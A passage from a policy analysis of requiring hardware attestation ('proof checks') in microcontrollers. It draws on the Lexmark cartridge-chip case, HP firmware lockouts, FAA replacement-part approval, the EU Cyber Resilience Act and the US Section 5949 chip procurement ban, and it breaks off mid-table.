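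Lexmark, an American printer company, sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them empty. Lexmark enforced this with a chip on each cartridge. The printer and the chip each calculated a code from data in the chip's memory, using a published algorithm, and the printer worked only if the codes matched. Static Control Components made a replacement chip, SMARTEK, that let other companies refill and resell the cartridges. Static Control advertised that finding Lexmark's code by trying every eight-byte combination would take years. At a billion attempts a second, it would take nearly 600 years, so Static Control must have found the code another way.

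Lexmark sued Static Control in December 2002, and a trial judge halted sales of the chip. The Sixth Circuit lifted that order in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004). The ruling dealt with two programs. The Toner Loading Program, stored on the cartridge chip, estimated how much toner was left and occupied 37 or 55 bytes, depending on the printer. The Printer Engine Program, stored in the printer, controlled the motors and paper feed, and its code filled more than 20 printed pages.

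Static Control admitted that it had copied the Toner Loading Program exactly. Judge Sutton held that the copying was probably lawful because the printer required it. Besides comparing codes, the printer ran a checksum, a calculation on every byte of the program, and stopped if the result did not match a value stored elsewhere on the chip. Static Control's expert testified that finding a new matching value for a changed program was "computationally impossible" without information that only Lexmark had, and Lexmark did not refute this. The checksum also covered the letters LXK, Lexmark's stock symbol, so Static Control had to copy them even though they did nothing to measure toner.

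Lexmark's expert said that more than 50 other programs could have done the job. Sutton replied that alternatives count only if they are practical, and this program had to fit in a tiny space and use just eight commands. NEC had made a related argument about its microcode, but needed a clean-room programmer to show how few choices there were.

The result would be different for a program that calculates the right answer rather than being the answer itself. In an earlier case over Nintendo's games console, a court found that copyright protected the program in each game cartridge that produced the unlocking signal, because many other programs could have produced the same signal. Attestation code is closer to Nintendo's program, so a rival could write its own code to sign challenges but could not safely copy the original maker's.

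Lexmark's other claims relied on section 1201(a)(2) of the copyright statute, which bans selling devices designed to get around a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Sutton held that the comparison of codes did not control access to the Printer Engine Program. The check stopped people from printing, but Lexmark had not encrypted the program, so anyone who bought the printer could read it from memory. Running the program also produced only paper movements, whereas running the code on a film disc produces the film, which has its own copyright protection.

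The ruling was preliminary and relied on the code being unencrypted, so printer makers could respond by encrypting it. Judge Merritt agreed with the result but wanted a broader rule. He warned that companies could otherwise use more elaborate programs or close off access to the code, and that carmakers could use lock-out chips to control the whole market for spare parts. In his view, a copyright owner should have to show that the rival's purpose was to pirate a copyrighted work. Merritt wrote only for himself, but Judge Feikens, who dissented on the Toner Loading Program, also agreed that Congress had not meant the anti-circumvention law to create monopolies in parts.

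A proof-check mandate could not rely on this law to penalise false replies from a chip. If the reply only switches on a motor, it gives access to no copyrighted work, and Lexmark's claim failed on similar facts. The mandate would need its own ban on false attestation. A supplier of encrypted AI models would have a better claim if copyright protects the model, because the false reply would then unlock a copyrighted work.

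### A microcontroller maker that also makes cartridge chips

Apex Microelectronics, the company behind the APM32F103 microcontroller, also sells chips for printer cartridges. It changed its English name to Geehy Microelectronics in September 2022, according to the trade publication Actionable Intelligence, which describes it as a chipmaking subsidiary of the Chinese company Ninestar. EE Times China's company profile, *极海微电子股份有限公司*, lists both APM32 microcontrollers and encryption chips for printer supplies. Geehy still uses the Apex name for cartridge chips, and Actionable Intelligence reported that it had launched replacements for the chips in several Brother toner cartridges.

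Static Control now appears to belong to the same group. *How Ninestar's Geehy Chip Business Remains in the U.S. Despite Federal Blacklist*, a post by toner on a trade forum critical of Ninestar, says that "Ninestar-linked interests" bought Static Control and that Geehy's American operation is at Static Control's old site.

At least one maker of a compatible microcontroller therefore has long experience of designing chips that pass another company's genuineness check. If a proof-check mandate relied on a fixed number or a poorly protected shared secret, passing the check would be a familiar problem for such companies.

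### Printer lockouts in 2025 and 2026

After selling a printer, the maker can update its firmware to reject cartridges that worked the day before. HP calls its version of this Dynamic Security and presents it as protection against counterfeits and security risks.

After a March 2025 update, many owners of HP laser printers reported that HP's own cartridges no longer worked, according to Hardware Upgrade's *HP blocca anche le cartucce di inchiostro originali* (2026). A January 2026 update extended Dynamic Security to at least eleven models, some several years old. The Italian site also reports that a printer belonging to Enrico Icardi, a company founder, rejected a newly installed HP cartridge as expired. HP's support staff reportedly told him that they could not change the expiry date, which HP's remote systems controlled, and that he should buy another cartridge.

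Owners of other brands have made similar complaints. Ortiz (2026), in *Should You Update Your Printer's Firmware?*, cites online posts about a Brother printer that rejected another maker's cartridges after an update and a Canon that would not print from a refilled cartridge. These individual accounts do not show how common the problem is.

American customers have had little success in court. HP settled a class action over a November 2020 update without paying damages, according to RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement*. In a separate Illinois case, customers accused HP of monopolising the replacement ink market and illegally tying printer sales to sales of its ink. Judge Martha Pacold dismissed the claims in September 2025 but let the customers try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *HP Gets Consumer Print Cartridge Monopoly Lawsuit Tossed for Now* (2025).

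The customers filed an amended complaint. In January 2026, HP asked for a permanent dismissal, arguing that little had changed (Wood, 2026, *HP Wants Antitrust Suit Over Third-Party Ink Tossed For Good*). In June, the customers replied that they had added detail about a "bait-and-switch" disclaimer on the printer boxes (Wood, 2026, *HP Customers Say Latest Third-Party Ink Suit Should Proceed*). The legal news service MLex has since reported a second dismissal. The first ruling found that the complaint did not state a valid claim, so it did not test whether HP's security reasons justified the lockout.

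Remote updates would be valuable for a proof check. If researchers broke one maker's check, the authority could update every safety module to reject the affected chip. Remote updates would also let a robot company block a competitor's chip that had no fault, even in robot arms that customers had already bought.

### Withholding models, network access and updates

A factory can leave out a robot arm's safety module because the module is inside the product. A company elsewhere could instead run the challenge and withhold something the arm needs.

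Suppose a robot arm uses an AI model to recognise objects, and the supplier delivers the model encrypted. The supplier's server challenges the arm's controller over the internet and releases the decryption key only after a correct reply. If a factory has fitted a compatible chip with no proof check and no approved key, the arm cannot decrypt the model. A network operator or the company that issues the arm's software updates could set the same condition.

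| What the company withholds | Who runs the challenge | What an arm with an unchecked chip can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted AI model | Model supplier | Run a model from another source |
| Network access | Network operator | Work offline |
| Software updates | Arm's manufacturer | Run the software it already has |

Network access allows the most continuous control, because the operator can repeat the challenge every day and disconnect an arm whose chip has lost its approval. Withholding updates could endanger the people standing next to the arm, because it would keep running with any faults the updates would have fixed.

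All three work only if the company at the other end wants to run the check. A model supplier that earns money from every customer has a reason to accept unchecked chips, so a legislature might have to require the check. That requirement could bind only companies in its jurisdiction, and a foreign supplier could serve the same arms. This method suits AI accelerators better than simple controllers, because accelerator owners often need models and updates from a few large companies. Governments have considered related checks on where such chips are located.

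A verifier outside the product does not affect a product that needs nothing from outside. The Creality printer stores its firmware in the microcontroller and can work without a network. A robot arm that repeats the same weld all day could be equally self-contained. The only possible verifier for such a machine is one inside it, so the law would have to require one there.

### Leaked keys and false refusals

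The damage from a leaked key depends on which key it is. If someone extracts the private key of one chip, the authority can cancel that chip's certificate, although a verifier without a network connection might not learn of the cancellation for years. A key shared by a million chips would be much harder to cancel, because every lawful machine containing one of them would stop working. The most serious leak would be the authority's own private key, because anyone who had it could issue certificates for any chip.

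False refusals would be a problem even if no key leaked. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 arms contain an unchecked chip, and the module refuses all 1,000. If loose connections and software faults also make it refuse 0.5% of the other 99,000, or 495 arms, about a third of the refusals would involve lawful arms. An inspector who treated every refusal as proof of a violation would repeat the mistake of the forum regular who guessed that Ukazu's chip was counterfeit.

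The harm from a false refusal also depends on the machine. A printer that stops is annoying, and a stopped robot arm may hold up a factory, but a drone that shuts down in flight can injure someone. A drone should therefore run the challenge before take-off. Makers would also need to offer a quick way to appeal, preferably one more effective than the support Icardi received.

### Who decides which chips have valid keys

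The main competition objection to attestation is that whoever issues the certificates decides who can sell chips. A robot company could accept only its preferred supplier's keys, and a dominant chipmaker could refuse to certify its rivals. The printer cases make this concern realistic, since HP's lockout checks whether a chip is HP's and does not test the ink's quality.

Competition law may not correct the problem. HP's customers have had two complaints dismissed. Static Control brought antitrust claims against Lexmark, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal of the federal ones, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Static Control Components, Inc v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc*. A jury did advise that Lexmark had misused its patents, and the court revived Static Control's false-advertising claim, but by then the dispute had lasted for years. Merritt had already warned that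 the cost of litigation alone could let a large company impose its will on a smaller rival.

An open certification body would be a better answer. It would publish the requirements for a proof check, test any maker's chip against them, and certify all who passed on the same terms. A GD32 with a working check would then get the arm moving, just as ST's chip would. The body would have to attack the samples it tested, because a simple demonstration would not reveal a weak check.

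Such testing would still favour large makers. If an evaluation cost $500,000, it would add five cents to each chip for a company that sold 10 million and $5 for one that sold 100,000. GigaDevice's average microcontroller costs a little over half a dollar, so the smaller company could not compete. The body could base its fees on sales, or a government could pay for the tests. Established chipmakers might also try to write the requirements around their own designs, which is a reason to give buyers, independent researchers and smaller makers a say in them.

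Certification lets rival chips compete only if equipment makers have to accept the certificates. A law could require every safety module to accept any chip that the certification body has approved, and forbid robot companies from adding conditions about who made it. Without such a law, a company could require its preferred supplier's key as well as the official certificate, which would still shut out certified rivals.

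## Approval of substitute parts in aviation

An airline that needs a new pump for an ageing aircraft can often buy one from a company that has no permission from the original manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows this, but the seller must first show that its pump is good enough. This reverses the burden of proof in the disputes over chips and copy controls, where whoever objected to a product had to show what was wrong with it.

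Independent makers are an established part of the industry. In the Federal Register's *Production and Airworthiness Approvals Part Marking and Miscellaneous Amendments* (2009), the FAA noted that aircraft manufacturers had once overseen most production of replacement parts, but that a growing share was being made outside their control. Chromalloy recently received approval for a turbine blade that fits the V2500 jet engine. According to AirPro News' *Chromalloy Earns FAA PMA for V2500 HPT Stage 1 Blade* (2026), the blade was the fifth V2500 part that Chromalloy had certified with Lufthansa Technik.

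### Why a replacement part needs approval

Under section 21.9 of the US aviation rules (eCFR, *Replacement and modification articles*), anyone who "knows, or should know" that a replacement part is reasonably likely to end up on a type-certificated product may not produce it without an approval, unless an exception applies. A type-certificated product is an aircraft, engine or propeller whose design the FAA has approved. An independent company normally needs a Parts Manufacturer Approval (PMA), which covers both the part's design and the factory's quality system.

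Honest labelling does not make an aircraft part approved. The FAA's *Unapproved Parts Notification* (2026), issued in August, covers 3D-printed accessories from a small business called MadeByMike3D, including cup holders for the Beechcraft Bonanza and control-yoke grips for the Cessna 150. The FAA reported no failures or accidents, according to Ryan's *FAA Flags 3D Printed Cockpit Accessories As Unapproved Parts* (2026). It still asked owners and repair shops to look for the accessories and to quarantine any in stock until someone had established whether they were eligible for installation.

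A proof-check mandate of this kind would let a regulator act against an unapproved chip without waiting for an injury, but the regulator might still act slowly. MadeByMike3D began selling its accessories in May 2024 and had stopped a year before the notice appeared.

### The identity and test routes

Section 21.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Application*, requires a PMA applicant to identify the aircraft or engine and the factory, and to supply drawings and specifications. The applicant must also show either that its design is identical to an approved one or, through tests and calculations, that the design meets the safety requirements for that aircraft or engine.

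To show identity, an applicant must prove that its design matches the approved one in every respect, including tolerances, materials and manufacturing processes, although the FAA may overlook cosmetic features such as colour. An applicant can usually do this only if it has the original drawings or a licence from the company that owns them. The FAA's *Part Manufacturer Approval Procedures* (2023) tells staff to reject identity claims that rely solely on reverse engineering. Measuring a finished part does not normally reveal the tolerances and processes its designers specified.

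A licensed second source of a microcontroller could meet this standard. The APM32 and CKS32 could not, because their silicon is a separate design.

The test route needs no cooperation from the original maker, and reverse engineering is an accepted way to develop the design. An applicant can show directly that its part meets the safety requirements, compare it with the original, or do both. It must also analyse how a failure of the part would affect the surrounding equipment and the aircraft. Competing chipmakers would need a similar route, so that the original maker could not keep them out.

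Comparing replacement parts with approved ones can be expensive. In August 2025 the FAA published draft guidance on how many engine parts to compare. One example called for 44 approved parts and 44 replacements, according to JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *FAA's AC poses new statistical test for ONLY two types of PMAs*. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association, a trade group, objected that statistics were unnecessary for features that engineers could measure directly.

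Large samples would be even less useful for a proof check. Chips made from the same masks have the same logic, so if one lacks the check, they all do. A subtle design flaw would also be in all 44. A regulator would learn more by paying skilled attackers to spend longer on a few chips.

Matching the original part is not always enough for approval. If the FAA has removed the original from service through an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, staff must reject a replacement unless the applicant shows that it does not create the same danger. A similar rule would be useful for chips, since the APM32 had both weaknesses that Obermaier and colleagues demonstrated in ST's readout protection.

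### A pump from application to installation

Suppose a company wants to sell a replacement hydraulic pump without a licence. It buys several approved pumps, measures them, has a laboratory analyse the metal, and produces its own drawings. Its tolerances cannot be wider than the range it measured unless it provides further justification.

FAA engineers decide how closely to supervise a project based on its risk, which they judge by the consequences of a failure, the company's experience and its relationship with the agency. They may watch the tests themselves or leave some checks to authorised private engineers. Certain authorised organisations can also issue Parts Manufacturer Approvals (PMAs).

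Once the engineers approve the design, another FAA office examines the factory and its quality system. A foreign factory can qualify only if overseeing it would not place an "undue burden" on the FAA. This condition could matter a great deal for chips, because most of the compatible microcontrollers discussed here come from Chinese companies. After approval, the company must monitor and investigate failures in service.

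Each pump is marked with the letters "FAA-PMA", the company's name or symbol, and a part number different from the original's, so a mechanic can see that it is a substitute and look up which aircraft it is approved for. Critical parts also need a serial number.

Responsibility then passes partly to the installer. US maintenance rules require a mechanic's work to leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered condition, though the owner or operator is primarily responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy. If the pump turns out to be unapproved, the FAA can act against the company that made it and can suspend the certificate of the mechanic who fitted it. The FAA (2016) warns that unapproved parts are hard to identify because they can closely resemble approved ones, and it advises repair shops to evaluate their suppliers as well as the parts they receive.

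### Exceptions for bolts, resistors and home-made parts

Section 21.9 has several exceptions, but they would rarely help the maker of a compatible microcontroller.

| Exception | Would it cover a replacement microcontroller? |
|---|---|
| Standard part made to a published specification | No, the FAA excludes programmable chips |
| Commercial part | Only if the holder of the approved design includes it in an FAA-approved list |
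| Part that an owner produces for its own aircraft | Only if the owner produced the chip |
| Part that a repair shop makes and uses in a repair | Only if the shop made the chip |

Until the 1990s, a standard part was typically something like a bolt, which any manufacturer could make from a published specification. Specifications for electronic parts often describe only how the part must perform. The FAA's *Replacement and Modification Parts* (1997) accepted such specifications for resistors, capacitors, transistors and simple chips that customers cannot program, but excluded processors, memories and other programmable chips.

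One commenter asked the FAA to accept programmable chips that had approved "pin-for-pin alternatives", arguing that the chips stopped being standard only after someone programmed them. The FAA refused, replying that such chips may behave differently depending on their program and on the voltages and signals applied to them, so matching pins could not guarantee the same performance. The GD32F103 illustrates the agency's concern, since it fits the same socket as ST's chip but may not start at 2.2 volts.

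The FAA accepts standard parts without certifying their makers and relies largely on customers to audit them, according to its *Standard Parts*. In the 1990s, two commenters complained that some manufacturers claimed to meet a standard without any evidence. A proof-check mandate that let chipmakers certify themselves against a published specification could have the same problem.

### Chips inside approved units

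Once a manufacturer solders a microcontroller into a flight computer, the chip is part of that unit's design. It does not need its own PMA just because it falls outside the standard-part exception. The FAA requires a PMA holder to mark the complete assembly, but not the individual parts inside it unless they have separate approvals.

A chipmaker that sells to the general market probably does not need approval either, because the unit maker produces the whole computer under its own approval. A company that sold chips specifically for repairing installed flight computers would have more reason to worry about section 21.9.

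The unit maker's main guidance is the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). It describes an acceptable method but is not legally binding, and it covers equipment in the three most safety-critical classes, A, B and C. The FAA is concerned that chipmakers rarely share their design data and do not usually develop their products to aviation standards, so the unit maker has to establish that the chip is suitable for its purpose.

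Approval begins with classifying the chip as simple or complex. FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) gives examples of both among microcontrollers. A 32-bit chip counts as simple if, among other things, only one component can take control of its internal connections. The STM32F103 is probably borderline, because a separate circuit can move data without the processor.

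The guidance expects the maker of a unit with a complex chip to:

- track the chipmaker's design changes and published lists of faults
- find and test a way around any known fault that affects the unit
- identify how the functions it uses could fail
- verify that the chip works as the unit needs it to.

In classes A and B, the unit maker should also show that unused functions cannot disrupt those in use. The FAA recommends switching off unused functions where possible, so an engineer could reasonably switch off a proof check that the flight software never calls. A mandate would therefore have to make the check a required function of the unit, so that the engineer had to test it rather than disable it.

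If the manufacturer wants to replace the STM32 in its flight computer with a GD32, it must revise the unit's design data, review the new chip's known faults and failure modes, and repeat any tests that the change affects. It must also classify the change as minor or major. For a PMA unit, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the basis for the approval, and the holder can agree to report such changes to the FAA in periodic lists. A major change needs approval first.

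Many flight computers instead have a technical standard order authorisation, another of the three production approvals covered by the FAA's *Production Approval Procedures* (2025). Their manufacturers can make minor changes without prior approval but must send the FAA any necessary revised data. A major change requires a new model designation and a new authorisation.

Under either approval, a factory that swapped chips without updating the design, as apparently happened with the Creality printers, would be making units that did not match what the FAA had approved, even if every unit worked perfectly.

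The manufacturer initially decides whether a change is minor, which is a weakness. The company might argue that losing a proof check has no appreciable effect because the computer behaves as before. A mandate should classify any change to the check, or to the chip that performs it, as major.

### Analysis: where prior approval would be practical

Aviation has licensed mechanics, maintenance records and regular inspections, so several people have a chance to notice an unapproved part. Microcontrollers also go into products such as 3D printers and toys, for which nobody keeps maintenance records. GigaDevice alone sells hundreds of millions of microcontrollers a year, and a regulator could not track them all into finished products.

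Even reviewing designs would take a large staff. If manufacturers submitted 20,000 controller changes a year and each took 40 hours to review, the regulator would need 800,000 hours, or about 440 full-time engineers. Manufacturers would also have to wait for approval before replacing a chip that had become scarce. For most connected products, general duties on the manufacturer would be more practical, and EU security law already imposes some.

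The owner's motives are a harder problem, because a proof check restricts what the owner can do and some owners would prefer a chip without one. Pilots and airlines, by contrast, have strong reasons to want sound parts, since a failure could kill them or ruin their business. The exception for owner-produced parts makes sense for a pilot repairing an old aeroplane, but the same exception for chips would be dangerous if it let someone planning an attack remove a safety check.

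Prior approval could still work for expensive machines with few makers and a dangerous function, such as DNA synthesisers. An agency could approve the whole machine, treat its controller as part of the approved design, and require a new review whenever the manufacturer changed the chip. Independent makers could qualify replacement controllers by showing that they withstand the same attacks as the original. Inspectors could visit laboratories and submit a harmless order without a valid proof to see whether the machine refused it. Synthesisers also need regular supplies of chemicals, so the law could require suppliers to sell only to laboratories with approved machines.

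Large drones are another candidate because aviation authorities already approve some of their designs. Most small drones have no type certificate, so section 21.9 does not cover their replacement parts, and a mandate would need separate rules for them. *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, a new FAA rule will let operators of some drones use inspection programmes written by the manufacturer or the owner. A mandate would have to stop owners from writing programmes that never examine the controller.

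## EU security rules and US purchasing rules for components

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes the company that sells a connected product, such as a thermostat or toy, responsible for the security of everything inside it, including the microcontroller. The EU does not approve each design the way the FAA approves aircraft parts. In the United States, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese companies, regardless of how well the chips work.

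The EU security rules and the US purchasing rules can each exclude an honestly labelled chip that infringes nobody's rights. Exclusion depends on what a product does under the EU law and on who made its chips under the US law. The main provisions of both laws start in December 2027.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act, published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software products whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to another device or a network. A USB socket for loading files is enough, so the Act covers most 3D printers and many robot arms. This definition is broader than those that left the Rio music player outside US copy-control law. The Act excludes some products that have their own security rules, including cars, medical devices and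 certified aviation equipment.

A microcontroller sold separately is also a product with digital elements, so GigaDevice will have to meet the Act's requirements for the chips it sells in the EU.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it and fuller details within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026) says the duty also covers products already on the market. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. As of December 2026, Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave December 2027 as the start.

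Units that reach the EU market before then are exempt from the main requirements unless someone later modifies them substantially. The requirements apply to each unit separately, so a thermostat built to a 2025 design must comply if its manufacturer first supplies that unit in 2028. A proof-check mandate written this way would stop factories from making new unchecked copies of old designs.

### Requirements that leave the method open

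From December 2027, companies may sell a product in the EU only if it meets the essential requirements in the Act's first annex. Where the requirements apply, the product must, among other things:

- have no known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in practice
- be secure in its default settings
- keep out people who have no authority to use it
- protect its programs and commands against changes the user has not authorised
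- allow the manufacturer to fix vulnerabilities through security updates.

The manufacturer must also deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Security updates are normally free.

The essential requirements do not mention secure start-up (a signature check on the firmware), though it is an obvious way to protect a program, because the European Parliament and Council wanted to set objectives and leave the choice of technology open. Each manufacturer assesses the risks of its own product, decides which requirements apply, and records how it meets them. If it decides that a requirement does not apply, it must explain why and deal with any related risk in another way, such as limiting the product to trusted settings or warning users of the danger.

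The requirement on programs protects users from changes they have not authorised. An owner who deliberately loads an unproven program into a robot arm has authorised the change, so a chip that runs it does not breach the requirement. The requirement would therefore not amount to a proof-check mandate, even if every manufacturer used secure start-up.

The ban on known vulnerabilities could be a problem for original chips as well as substitutes. No update can repair the flawed readout protection in ST's STM32F103 and its replacements. Compliance will probably depend on what a product containing one of these chips uses the protection for. A thermostat that relied on it to hide a secret key shared by every unit would have a serious weakness, while a thermostat that stored nothing secret might not.

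### A lighter class for chips without security functions

According to Alston & Bird, most products fall into a default category, and manufacturers of these products may assess compliance themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the products that matter more to security and need a stricter assessment. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories* notes that the regulation has been in force since 21 December 2025 and does not amend the Cyber Resilience Act itself.

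| Microcontroller | Class | How its maker shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No listed security functions | Default | Its own assessment |
| Security-related functions, such as secure start-up | Important, class I | Its own assessment if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside assessor |
| Tamper-resistant, designed for AVA_VAN level 2 or 3 | Important, class II | An outside assessor or an EU security certificate |
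| Secure element, designed for AVA_VAN level 4 or above | Critical | An EU security certificate if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

AVA_VAN is a scale from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A chip at a higher level should withstand a more capable attacker.

A microcontroller belongs in class I if it has functions such as encryption, authentication or secure key storage that help protect products or networks "beyond the microcontroller itself". The European Commission gives a secure boot chain (secure start-up in stages) as an example. A chip with a proof check would probably belong in class I. It would move to class II if its designers also meant it to resist tampering at the stated level.

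A compatible chip without the check would fall into the default category if it had no other listed function. Its maker could then carry out the assessment itself, without applying any recognised standard. A maker that included the check would face a stricter procedure.

Putting chips without a security function in a lighter class makes some sense, because the classes determine how thoroughly someone examines that function, and these chips give an assessor little to examine. This would be a serious flaw if the Act regulated only chips, but it also regulates the finished product, so a thermostat company cannot use its chip's lighter class to excuse a missing protection.

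A chip's class does not pass to the product that contains it. The Commission gives the example of a news app with a built-in browser. The app's maker does not have to follow the assessment procedure for browsers, but must show that the whole app is secure, including the browser. Similarly, a thermostat with a class II microcontroller stays in the default category unless the thermostat's main function is on the list. The list includes smart locks, home security cameras and alarm systems because they protect people's physical security, but it does not include ordinary thermostats.

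The requirements for the finished product therefore close the gap in law. In practice, their effect depends heavily on how honestly and carefully the thermostat company assesses its own product, because no outside assessor has to check it before it goes on sale.

### A thermostat with a cheaper chip

Suppose a Danish company sells a connected thermostat under its own brand and pays a factory in Vietnam to build it. The thermostat contains an STM32 model that checks the firmware's signature at start-up. The company's risk assessment relies on this check to stop an attacker from installing altered firmware, which could switch off the heating or attack other devices in the home. In March 2028 the factory replaces the STM32 with a compatible chip that costs 60 cents less and runs the same firmware without checking its signature.

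The Act requires the company to have procedures that keep a production series in compliance and to take account of design changes, so the company needs a way to learn that the factory has changed the chip. It must also update its risk assessment, because the protection described there no longer exists. Finally, it must exercise due diligence so that any component it buys does not compromise the product's security.

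In the Act's preamble, the European Parliament and Council list four steps that due diligence may include:

1. Check whether the component has the CE mark, by which its manufacturer declares that it complies.
2. Look at its history of security updates.
3. Search public databases for known vulnerabilities.
4. Run additional security tests.

Only the last of these would reliably reveal the missing check. The new chip may properly have a CE mark as a default-category microcontroller, and a vulnerability database is unlikely to record that a chip never had a particular feature.

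Once it knows about the swap, the company can go back to ST's chip or protect the firmware in another way, such as by having it verify the signature on each update before installing it. That would stop an attacker who sent a false update over the internet, but not one who opened the case and wrote directly to the chip. For a thermostat on a living-room wall, the company could reasonably argue that an intruder has easier ways to do harm. If the authorities accepted this, the cheaper chip would be lawful. The argument would be much weaker for a robot arm in a factory, where many people can reach the controller and a changed program could injure someone.

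If the risk assessment still requires the check and nothing replaces it, every thermostat with the new chip fails the requirement on programs. The company must then correct the fault or, as appropriate, withdraw or recall the product. A firmware update cannot add a routine to the chip's permanent memory, so the company might have to replace circuit boards.

Different rules apply to someone who changes the chip after the thermostat has gone on sale. A repair business that fits the unchecked chip and resells the thermostat may have made a "substantial modification". If so, it takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part of the product it affected, or for the whole product if the change affects the security of the whole. The Act's exemption for spare parts covers only those that replace identical components and follow the same specifications, so a separately designed chip does not qualify.

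The Act imposes no duty on an owner who replaces the chip in their own thermostat and keeps the thermostat, because they haven't supplied anything to anyone. This is reasonable for a law that protects users, but a proof-check mandate would have to cover that owner too.

### Who answers for the swap

The Danish company is the manufacturer because the Act gives that role to anyone who has a product made and markets it under their own name. The company remains responsible even if the factory changed the part without asking, although it may be able to recover its losses from the factory under their contract.

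| Business | Main duties | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Security of the whole product, documents, updates and reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Importer | Supply only compliant products and check the manufacturer's documents | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Distributor, such as a shop | Check the CE mark and documents, and stop supplying a product it has reason to think fails | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |

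If the brand belonged to a company outside the EU, the business that brought the thermostats into the EU would have an importer's duties. An importer that sold them under its own name would be treated as the manufacturer.

The Act probably does not cover the chipmaker's sale in this example. It covers components that companies place on the EU market separately, but the chipmaker sells this chip in Vietnam, and the chip enters the EU only inside a thermostat. If the chipmaker sold the chip in the EU, it would have to comply with the Act and tell customers what they need to know to build a secure product. In any case, the thermostat company is better placed to judge what the chip has to protect.

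Importers and shops mostly check documents, and the old chip's documents would look valid. National authorities can also inspect the product itself. They must carry out coordinated checks on particular kinds of product, and may buy samples without identifying themselves. The manufacturer's technical file must include photographs or illustrations of a hardware product's markings and internal layout, so an inspector could open a thermostat and compare its chips with the picture. A mismatch would not prove a breach, but the company would have to explain it. The required software bill of materials, which lists software components, would be less useful because it does not have to include chips.

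The threat of a fine may not deter a company from swapping chips if inspections are rare. Saving 60 cents on each of 300,000 thermostats would save €180,000. If the company saw a 1% chance of a €5 million fine, the expected cost would be €50,000, so the swap would still be profitable. A recall at €50 per thermostat would cost €15 million. With the same 1% chance, it would add €150,000 to the expected cost, bringing the total to €200,000, more than the swap would save.

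### What US agencies may not buy

Section 5949 applies to chips from particular companies and has no comparable test of what a chip does. It names SMIC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates. The US government can extend the ban to companies it finds are owned by, controlled by or connected to the government of a country of concern, according to the law firm alert *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*.

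From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products that include these companies' chips, with limited exceptions. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the ban extends to products that use other products containing the chips. A thermostat with an acceptable microcontroller could therefore fall under the ban because of a memory chip in its wireless module.

The detailed rule was still a proposal in the spring of 2026. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, released it on 17 February and invited comments until 20 April, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed FAR Rule on Semiconductors* gave no date for the final rule but told contractors to expect the ban to start on time, because Congress had set the start date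 by statute.

The proposal covers federal purchases of every size, including off-the-shelf goods, according to the National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips Unpacking Proposed Section 5949 Supply Chain Ban*. An agency buying a single thermostat would have to follow it. But the proposal does not generally ban contractors from using the restricted chips in their own businesses, and it does not restrict sales to private customers, so a car factory could still buy a robot arm that the Defense Department could not.

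### Whether the ban could cover GigaDevice chips

GigaDevice is not one of the three named companies, but it pays other companies to make its chips. According to several law firms' summaries, the ban covers semiconductors that a named company "designed, produced, or provided". Under that wording, it would cover a microcontroller that GigaDevice designed and SMIC manufactured, whatever name was on the package. It would not cover the same design made by a company that isn't named, unless the ban covered GigaDevice itself. The same test would apply to ST's chips.

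A buyer cannot tell from the package whether a named company made the chip, because the package shows GigaDevice's name. The GD32F103 contains two dies that could come from different factories, and one die from a named company would be enough for the ban to apply. A chip designer can also use more than one factory for the same model, so the answer may change from batch to batch. Without knowing which factory made each die, it is not safe to say that GigaDevice's microcontrollers in general are allowed or banned.

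The ban could also cover GigaDevice as a whole if it turned out to be an affiliate of a named company or if the government added it to the list. Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* notes that the list can grow.

A company selling thermostats to an agency would have to trace its chips through several businesses. It buys finished boards from a factory, the factory buys chips from a distributor, and the distributor buys them from GigaDevice, which may be the only one that knows who made the silicon. A practical method is for each business, starting with the chip's designer, to give its customer a written statement. JD Supra advises contractors to start reviewing their supply chains before the final rule appears.

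The EU Act provides more limited tracing. For ten years, each business must be able to tell the authorities who supplied it with a product. An authority could use these records to trace a chip back one sale at a time, but the records might stop at GigaDevice without identifying the factory.

A supplier could also honestly declare in writing that it had used ST's chips and be wrong, as buyers of the relabelled CKS32 would have been. An older US ban on certain foreign telecoms equipment has had related problems. GAO's *Telecommunications*, a September 2026 report from the US government's audit office, concluded that complying with the ban required better information sharing.

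### Testing the function or tracing the maker

The two laws can lead to opposite results for the same chip. Suppose a thermostat's risk assessment calls for a firmware check, and nothing in the thermostat other than the chip provides one.

| Chip in the thermostat | Sale in the EU | Purchase by a US agency |
|---|---|---|
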